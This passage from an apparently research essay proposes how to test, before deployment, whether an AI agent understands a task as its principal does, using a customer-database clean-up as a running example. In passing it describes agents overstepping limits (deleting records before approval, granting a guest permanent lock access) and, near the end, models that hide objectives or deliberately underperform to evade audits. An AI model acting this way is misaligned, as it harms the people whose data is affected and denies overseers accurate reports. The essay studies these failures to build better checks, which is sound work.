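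The proofs make the strong assumption that the system is rational, meaning that it always chooses what scores highest under a fixed reward function. Language models don't reliably do this, since their choices can vary with wording, role and context. Brown and colleagues also show that a tester who can only observe a system's choices can never certify exact alignment, because the system might choose differently next time.

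Their biggest assumption, as they acknowledge, is that the person and the system describe the world with the same features. The misunderstanding about approval violates this assumption. The manager and the agent might both give a large penalty to "deletion without approval" and agree on every trade-off that involves it. But the manager counts any deletion before approval, while the agent counts only deletions that the manager never signs off. An agent that was about to delete the records would therefore pass the test. The test's questions compare how much each side cares about each feature, so the manager first needs to establish that both sides mean the same thing by it. An ordered map or a card sort can help with that.

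### Differences that show up in conversation

Once the work has started, the agent's messages provide more evidence. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) looked for mismatches in the conversations of 20 pairs of people playing a video game. Each pair had to find and photograph targets over four eight-minute levels. One player had text descriptions of the targets but could not see far, and the other had good binoculars but no descriptions, so they had to talk to each other.

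A language model tracked what each player seemed to believe and flagged four kinds of discrepancy.

| Discrepancy | Definition | In the database example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | One partner's model lacks something the other believes | The agent knows that the backup failed, and the manager doesn't |
| Belief contradiction | One believes something and the other believes the opposite | The manager believes deletion waits for approval, and the agent believes it doesn't |
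| False belief | Known facts contradict the belief | The agent believes that the database keeps deleted records for thirty days |
| Unsupported belief | Nothing confirms or contradicts the belief | The agent believes that two accounts belong to one customer, and no record settles it |

This classification is more useful than a single similarity score for repairing a misunderstanding, because each kind needs a different response. Telling the manager about the failed backup fixes the omission, but the manager has to decide how to resolve the contradiction about approval.

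The pairs produced 1,447 discrepancies, most of them omissions. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz predicted each pair's number of discrepancies in the last level by averaging its counts from the first three levels. The predicted and actual numbers correlated at 0.56. They warn that this may show only that some pairs consistently have more discrepancies than others, not that early discrepancies lead to later ones. They did not predict how well the pairs did, and they checked whether discrepancies go with worse results by comparing the scores of only two pairs, which is far too few.

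The total averages about 18 discrepancies per level, or more than two a minute. A monitor that interrupted for each one would make the work impossible, so a usable one would have to pick out the few that matter. Lindley and colleagues point out that classifying a discrepancy doesn't show whether it matters for what is about to happen. The method also needs people to talk. If the agent's only message is "Starting the clean-up now", it contains nothing to compare with the manager's idea of approval.

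Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Humans' ALMANAC*, asked people what they were thinking as they worked. In 25 pairs, one person had a map showing a route and had to help the other draw it, using only text messages. The system paused them three times to ask about the team's goal, their partner's intentions and their own reasoning. Afterwards, they reviewed each of their actions and answered the same questions about it, with their earlier answers as reminders. The dataset, ALMANAC, covers 2,987 actions.

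The researchers then tested six language models on predicting what people would do next and what they had been thinking. Information about people's thoughts helped the models predict behaviour, but the models had limited success inferring the thoughts themselves. The database agent may therefore fail to notice from the manager's messages that the manager means something different by "approval". People partly reconstructed their reasons after the task and may have tidied them up, which is a weakness of the dataset.

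Poelitz and colleagues had forty people solve puzzles by text chat with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. One partner could see a pattern of four pieces and had to describe it to the other, who chose from 24 similar pieces. In half of the pairs, the partner giving instructions could also see the other's progress.

Pairs with this shared view reproduced the pattern more often. The other pairs asked and corrected less, although the researchers had expected them to do so more to make up for the missing view, as people do with each other. GPT-4.1 sometimes ignored questions. When one person asked "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next instruction. In another case, a person told it to rotate a piece and had to give the same correction again in the next puzzle.

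GPT-4.1 is old by late-2026 standards, and current agents may well converse better, but the benefit of a shared view probably depends less on the model. The manager sees nothing between the instruction and the result, which is the worse of the two conditions. A live list of the records marked for deletion could help more than a longer conversation.

### Working backwards from actions

Actions can reveal a misunderstanding even when nobody says anything. In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021) simulated heart operations in which a junior anaesthetist must give the drug protamine. The surgeon expects it in small doses, because giving it all at once can endanger the patient, but the junior may wrongly believe that a single dose is correct.

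The researchers' program starts with a probability for each possible understanding and updates it as the person acts:

P(understanding | actions) ∝ P(understanding) × P(first action | understanding) × P(second action | understanding) × …

It does this for every team member and reports a misalignment if their most probable understandings differ.

In the database example, suppose the agent has a 20% chance of misunderstanding approval, and it then opens the deletion tool without first sending the manager a list. If an agent that misunderstands approval does this 80% of the time, and one that understands it does so 10% of the time, the chance of a misunderstanding rises to 67% (0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08)). That is a good reason to stop the agent before it deletes anything.

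In 300 simulated operations, the junior misunderstood the procedure 155 times. Using only what happened before the surgeon asked for the drug, the program detected 119 of these misunderstandings (76.8%). Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, so it also raised about 65 false alarms in the 145 operations where the junior had understood. The junior had misunderstood in 65% of the operations with an alarm, compared with 52% of all operations. Seo and colleagues consider false alarms less important when a life is at stake, but a manager who got this many would soon ignore them.

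In a second simulation, a nurse might fetch the wrong instrument. The program detected 75.9% of the misunderstandings from the first few steps and 98.5% from the complete record. Detection gets easier as the work goes on but becomes less useful, because by the time the record is complete, the nurse could already have delivered the instrument.

These results are close to a best case. The researchers gave the program the probability of each action under each understanding, and they had used the same probabilities to generate the simulated operations. Nobody can simply write down such probabilities for a new AI agent, and they may change whenever its developer updates the model. But an agent's log can record every command it runs, whereas recording what people do in an operating room takes cameras and sensors.

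### Agreement that goes out of date

Even if the manager and the agent understand each other fully at first, they may not a few days later. Lindley and colleagues argue that shared records such as goals and plans can stay the same while what they mean for the work changes. They describe a cycle in which people and agents build a shared understanding, act on it, gradually lose it and have to rebuild it.

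Suppose on Wednesday the sales department starts creating two records for every customer with two delivery addresses. The manager's instruction is still "remove the duplicate records", but an agent that follows it will now delete records the company needs. Monday's card sort can't show this. Repeating it on Thursday might not help either, because both sides could put the same five cards in the same order as before.

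Lindley and colleagues saw this kind of drift in practice. Members of a machine learning team believed they were pursuing the same objective but had slightly different ideas of the priorities or of what would count as success. They often didn't notice these differences until their next meeting. In the researchers' own shared workspace, agents consulted the written goals first, but these often stayed unchanged while the team developed its ideas in meetings. The workspace also contained transcripts of 186 meetings, and it was hard to know which of this material an agent was using.

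This evidence comes from a few small teams, one of them the researchers' own. It shows that drift happens but not how often, and nobody has yet tested whether the proposed cycle helps teams avoid mistakes. Tang and colleagues' figures suggest that problems persist. After a coding session with a misalignment, the next session in the same project also had a misalignment 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. Some of this difference may be because some projects are harder than others.

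Checking everything again every day would take too much of the manager's time. Lindley and colleagues suggest checking again at "consequential moments", when an action depends on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. For the database, that moment is just before the first deletion. The agent could show the manager the current list with a few borderline cases, including a customer with two addresses, and ask whether each record should still be deleted. But an agent that takes approval to mean sign-off on finished work has no reason to stop there, so the manager would have to build the stop into the deletion tool.

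## How would a test before deployment be built and validated?

There is no established procedure for testing whether an AI agent understands a task as its principal does. Researchers also lack a standard way to study people's mental models of AI systems. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a workshop proposal, list interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting among the methods in use. They warn that the results are hard to compare because each method rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is.

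The test described below is therefore a proposal. It combines methods that researchers have tried separately, and nobody has yet tried the combination.

### The closest existing protocols

The short "driving test" of values by Brown and colleagues comes closest to a formal protocol. They look for the smallest set of questions that satisfies two conditions:

P(pass | shortfall > ε) ≤ δ₁

P(fail | shortfall ≤ ε) ≤ δ₂

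The shortfall is how much worse the system's choices turn out than the best possible ones, judged by the person's own values in the situation where that difference is largest. The tester chooses ε, the largest acceptable shortfall; δ₁, the acceptable chance that a bad system passes; and δ₂, the acceptable chance that a good one fails. The proofs for this method don't cover language models, but the manager can still fix both error rates before the test.

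*INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests what agents do rather than what they answer. The researchers write valid, invalid and incomplete everyday requests for each setting of each command an agent can use. The agent should carry out the valid requests, refuse or question the invalid ones, and ask about the incomplete ones. In one example, a user wanted a smart lock to admit a guest every week, which the lock couldn't do, and the agent gave the guest permanent access. The researchers then reword the requests without changing their meaning, to find versions likely to make the agent fail. Across 80 toolkit interfaces, this approach exposed more errors with fewer attempts than the methods they compared it with.

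Their approach assumes that the tester already knows what the user wants. It also builds test cases from the settings of individual commands, so it would probably miss an AI deleting the right records before getting approval.

### Matching the method to the question

Cooke and colleagues say that different elicitation methods may reach different kinds of knowledge. This is consistent with the weak agreement between methods in human teams, so the manager should choose a method to suit each question.

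| What the manager wants to know | Method | In the database example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which parts of the task belong together | Similarity ratings or an open card sort | Whether the agent connects approval with deletion |
| What comes first, or what affects what | Ordered map, or causal map for quantities | Whether approval comes before deletion |
| Who may decide | Closed card sort | Whether the agent thinks it can approve the list itself |
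| Which goal gives way in a conflict | Forced choices | Whether the agent would miss Friday to finish the order histories |
| What the cards leave out | Free description, before any cards | Whether the agent plans to erase the records permanently |

### Why a ranking of goals is not enough

Rankings of priorities did not predict performance in the SimCity study. More fundamentally, they don't show how much of one priority the manager or the agent would give up for another. Suppose both rank checking the order histories above finishing by Friday. The manager would accept a delay of up to three days to check another hundred histories, but the agent would accept only one. If a hundred histories remain on Friday and checking them would take two days, the manager would want the agent to continue, but the agent would stop checking and start deleting.

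They disagree about how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another, which Keeney (2002) calls a value trade-off in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*. A ranking doesn't contain this information.

Rating each goal's importance doesn't solve the problem. If the agent could leave at most five histories unchecked, thoroughness should count for much less in this job than if it could leave five thousand. But in two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), people's direct ratings of a goal's importance did not change with how much was at stake. Weights inferred from their trade-offs did change, though less than they should have.

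The manager should therefore state the stakes in the questions, as in the earlier ones about finishing two or four days late. Both sides answer them, and the manager compares where each side's answers switch from yes to no.

Studies of language models give another reason to test with concrete conflicts. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared questionnaire answers about values with choices in 15,000 scenarios based on Reddit requests for advice. The two correlated at only about 0.3 for language models and 0.4 for people. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that the priorities of ten models shifted between an abstract questionnaire and concrete conflicts. In nine of the ten, conformity, which includes not breaking norms, became less important relative to other values. Some of the shift may come from the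 change of format, but an agent's general statement that it respects rules is weak evidence of what it will choose.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a model for writing the questions. They took 12 pairs of conflicting values and wrote three scenarios for each, set in public, professional and personal life. The manager could do the same with four goals: thorough checks, the deadline, the safety of the data and few interruptions. Four goals make six pairs, and writing one question for each pair at each of three levels of stakes gives 18 questions.

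Their results also show how easily the framing of a question can change the answer. Asking a model to argue from a particular role nearly always moved its priorities towards that role, and forcing a choice under time pressure moved them towards security and achieving goals. The manager should therefore keep roles and emergencies out of the scenarios unless the real job has them. It also makes sense to ask each question with and without the option "stop and ask the manager". An agent that always takes this option is probably safe, but its answers don't show which goal it would sacrifice if nobody replied.

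### Choosing the concepts and the critical relations

Building the test starts with a task analysis. Resick and colleagues prepared theirs by reading a guidebook to SimCity, playing the game and interviewing experienced players. For the database, someone could read the documentation, do a small clean-up by hand and talk to the person who did the last clean-up.

The manager then lists the goals, but this list will probably be incomplete. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to write down every objective that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had already made. The students then ticked the relevant items on a list of 28. The 62 who completed the exercise correctly ticked 13.6 items on average and had left 7.6 of these off their own lists. Ticking an item is easy, so some of the missed items may have mattered little. But 71%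 had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest, and 10% had missed the most important one.

The manager should therefore follow the same procedure, listing goals from memory and then going through a longer list prepared by someone else. Feng and colleagues' method is a good source for this list. The deletion tool might have settings for which records to delete, when to delete them and whether anyone can recover them. Going through these settings would prompt the manager to consider permanent erasure, which the original five cards left out.

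The cards should also include a few plausible mistakes, such as the sign-off card suggested earlier and "erase deleted records to free storage". *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* points out that all such answers depend on how the person interprets the question, so a colleague should try the cards first.

Before anyone sees the agent's answers, the manager marks the critical relations. Huang and colleagues advise users to state which data an agent may open, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval. They haven't tested whether this advice helps, but it is a useful checklist for finding relations that the agent must get right. For the database, the manager might choose four:

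- The manager approves the list before the agent deletes anything.
- Only the manager can approve the list, and silence is not approval.
- Records added to the list later need new approval.
- A working backup exists before the first deletion.

This list should be short. If the manager marks thirty relations as critical, nearly every agent will get at least one wrong, and the manager will start making exceptions.

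### How much of the principal's time it takes

Rating every pair of concepts quickly becomes expensive. The times below assume the pace of Johnson and Goldsmith's students, about six pairs a minute.

| Concepts | Pairs to rate | Time for one round | Time for two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 45 | 7 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 190 | 31 minutes | 62 minutes |
| 30 | 435 | 71 minutes | 142 minutes |

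If the order of each pair matters, the number of ratings doubles. Using only ten concepts keeps that number small, but Johnson and Goldsmith found that students' scores predicted their grades much better with thirty concepts than with a handful.

Cooke and colleagues suggest identifying the most informative pairs in advance and rating only those. Nobody knows which pairs these are in a new task, but the manager can rate just the pairs that include a concept from a critical relation. If four of 20 concepts appear in critical relations, this leaves 70 of the 190 pairs, which take about 11 minutes to rate.

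The manager could then spend about 10 minutes listing goals, 10 marking critical relations, 12 putting 20 cards in order, 11 rating pairs and 9 on the forced choices. Repeating the last three tasks brings the total to 84 minutes. (The times for the goals, the critical relations and the choices are guesses.)

In the earlier example, restoring wrongly deleted records would take 40 hours, so an 84-minute test would have to lower the chance of a wrongful deletion by at least 3.5 percentage points to save time on average. A reduction that large is plausible for a job with a serious risk of misunderstanding, but not for most small requests. The test is easier to justify if the agent does the same job every month, since most of the preparation needs doing only once.

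### Collecting the answers

The manager completes the card, rating and choice tasks twice, a few days apart, and finishes both rounds before seeing anything from the agent. If the manager's answers in the two rounds agree on 18 of 20 questions, we can't expect the agent to match all 20. If the manager changes an answer about a critical relation, there is no standard to test the agent against on that relation until the manager settles on an answer.

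The agent answers in the same configuration it will use for the work, and describes its plan freely before it sees any cards. Each repetition takes place in a new session, with the cards shuffled and the questions reworded. Kuric and colleagues ran each of their card-sorting prompts four times. Four runs are enough to compare averages but far too few to test a critical relation. An agent that gets a relation right all four times could still have an error rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. To bring this limit below 5%, the agent has to get the relation right in all of 59 sessions.

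The manager can estimate how often the agent gets a relation wrong by testing it on a random sample of ordinary rewordings. Searching for the rewordings most likely to make it fail, as Feng and colleagues do, finds more errors but exaggerates how common they are, so the manager should keep the two uses separate.

Somebody also has to compare the agent's free description with the manager's, and a language model can do a first pass. Zhang and colleagues had a language model score free answers for the values expressed in them, and its scores agreed with people's scores about as well as people's scores agreed with each other. But the manager should personally read any part of the agent's description that covers the critical relations.

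### Baselines and pass rules

An agent's score of 83% for the order of 20 cards means little until it is compared with chance and with the manager's own consistency. Random orders would score about 65% on average with the formula from the operating-room study. If the manager's two rounds agree at 95%, the agent is 60% of the way from chance to the manager's consistency, because (83 − 65)/(95 − 65) = 0.60.

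A test that uses a small set of concepts also needs to check whether similarity could be due to chance. In an example by Cooke and colleagues, a pilot and a navigator share two of the nine distinct links in their networks, and that similarity would have a 30% chance of occurring by accident.

For a third comparison, two colleagues could read the same instruction and files as the agent and then order the same cards. If they average 86%, they are 70% of the way from chance to the manager's consistency, only slightly ahead of the agent. If they too put approval after deletion, the instruction is unclear and the manager should rewrite it. In their map-drawing study, Chen and colleagues similarly compared people's answers during the task with what the same people wrote about their thinking afterwards, and with what other people wrote about the same point.

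The test needs separate rules for the critical relations and the overall score. For the overall score, the agent should agree with the manager about as closely as informed colleagues do. If it falls short, the manager looks at the individual differences, many of which may be harmless. A high overall score can't make up for an error on a critical relation.

One wrong answer about a critical relation can't be enough to reject an agent. Four relations in 59 sessions make 236 answers. If a safe agent gives a wrong answer 1% of the time by accident, it has about a 91% chance of getting at least one of them wrong and being rejected. The manager therefore needs to set δ₂ as well as δ₁.

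A wrong answer should instead stop the deployment until the manager knows the cause. If the agent misread a card, the manager rewrites the card and starts a new set of sessions. If the agent misunderstood the job, the manager corrects the instruction and tests it on new cases, since the agent could pass the old ones by repeating the correction. If the agent occasionally puts approval after deletion for no apparent reason, more testing won't help, and the manager should build the approval step into the deletion tool.

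### When the principal is an organisation

The customer database may belong to several departments. Suppose the head of sales would accept no delay to check another hundred histories, while the head of finance would accept a delay of six days. Their average is three days, which neither wants. Cooke and colleagues advise against averaging people whose answers differ widely, because the result may not represent anyone.

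Resick and colleagues used a better procedure for their expert answers. Three experts filled in the questionnaire separately, then discussed their differences and agreed on a single set of answers. They resolved their disagreements easily, but they were researchers on one project who knew the same game. Departments with different interests will find it harder. Answering separately still matters because otherwise everyone may adopt the most senior person's view. Bond and colleagues describe a case in which one of them drew up a technology company's objectives from the separate views of 12 executives.

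Some disagreements will remain after the meeting. The organisation should then name one person to decide each critical relation, such as the head of finance for anything that affects invoices. Until that person decides, the agent's instructions should describe the matter as open and require the agent to stop and ask.

Scoring the agent against each person separately is also worthwhile. Cooke and colleagues report a study in which the lowest agreement between any two members predicted a team's performance better than other ways of combining the scores. If the agent agrees closely with sales but hardly at all with finance, the average would hide the disagreement with finance, the department most likely to object.

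### Planting misunderstandings

Before anyone relies on such a test, researchers need to check whether it detects misunderstandings they introduced themselves. They could prepare 200 agents for a range of tasks and give half of them a misunderstanding. For example, some agents could receive a company handbook that wrongly defines approval as sign-off on finished work. Others could be misinformed about who can approve, how much delay is acceptable or whether the database keeps deleted records. The people running the test wouldn't know which agents had a misunderstanding.

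The researchers would also have to check in a simulation that the planted misunderstanding changes what the agent does. Otherwise a failure to detect it might only mean that the agent ignored the handbook.

Handbooks make the test fairly easy, because an agent that has read the wrong definition will probably repeat it when asked. *AuditBench* (2026), which compares ways of finding hidden behaviours in AI models, warns that models that confess freely are trivial to detect and poor substitutes for models that conceal something. The study should therefore include some agents trained to give the right answers but still act on the misunderstanding.

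The test may well fail on these agents. *AuditBench* describes one exercise in which three of four teams of auditors found a model's hidden objective. In another, access to only a model's inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. Card sorts and ratings also use only inputs and outputs. The researchers should report detection rates for honest and concealed misunderstandings separately, because a good average could come entirely from the honest ones, which are easier to detect.

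### Does the test add anything to reading the plan?

The test must do more than detect planted mistakes, because a manager might find the same ones by reading the agent's plan. In the next stage, agents would receive ordinary instructions for tasks not used to develop the test. One group of people would review the plans and predict which agents would make a serious mistake, while another group would run the test. The agents would then do the work on copies of the real systems.

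Both groups should have the same time. If the test takes 84 minutes and the plan review takes five, the test might do better only because someone spent longer thinking about the task.

The analysis could follow Resick and colleagues, who first used gaming experience and earlier performance to explain 19% of the variation in how quickly teams adapted. Adding the similarity and accuracy of the members' networks explained another 12%. In the new study, the first step would include the model, the difficulty of the task and the plan reviewers' predictions. The second would add the test scores, and the researchers would check whether they improve prediction on new tasks.

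Suppose 100 agents go on to break a critical relation, and the two methods catch these numbers of them:

| | Plan review catches it | Plan review misses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test catches it | 55 | 15 |
| Test misses it | 5 | 25 |

The test catches 70 and the plan review 60, but the test's value as an addition to the plan review depends on the 15 that only the test catches. If the test had caught 58 of the 60 that the plan review found and two others, it would have caught as many as the plan review but added very little to it.

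The main outcome should be whether the agent breaks a critical relation, because that is the mistake the manager fears. The researchers should also record:

- how often the agent chooses the wrong goal in a conflict
- how many hours it takes to repair the damage
- how many safe agents the test stops
- how much of the principal's time it takes
- whether correcting a misunderstanding that the test found changes what the agent does.

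The study would have to be large. If 3% of runs break a critical relation, researchers need more than 3,000 runs to see 100 cases. This is feasible because the runs take only computer time. But runs of one agent on one task tend to resemble each other, so fifty different tasks would be more informative than thousands of runs of the database clean-up.

The researchers should also decide in advance what would count against the method. It would have failed if agents with planted misunderstandings scored about the same as the others, or if agents that got every critical relation right broke those relations as often as agents that got some wrong. It would not be worth using if it added nothing to a plan review of the same length. And the manager should just ask "What has to happen before you delete a record?" if that question revealed as many mistakes as the cards, ratings and choices together.
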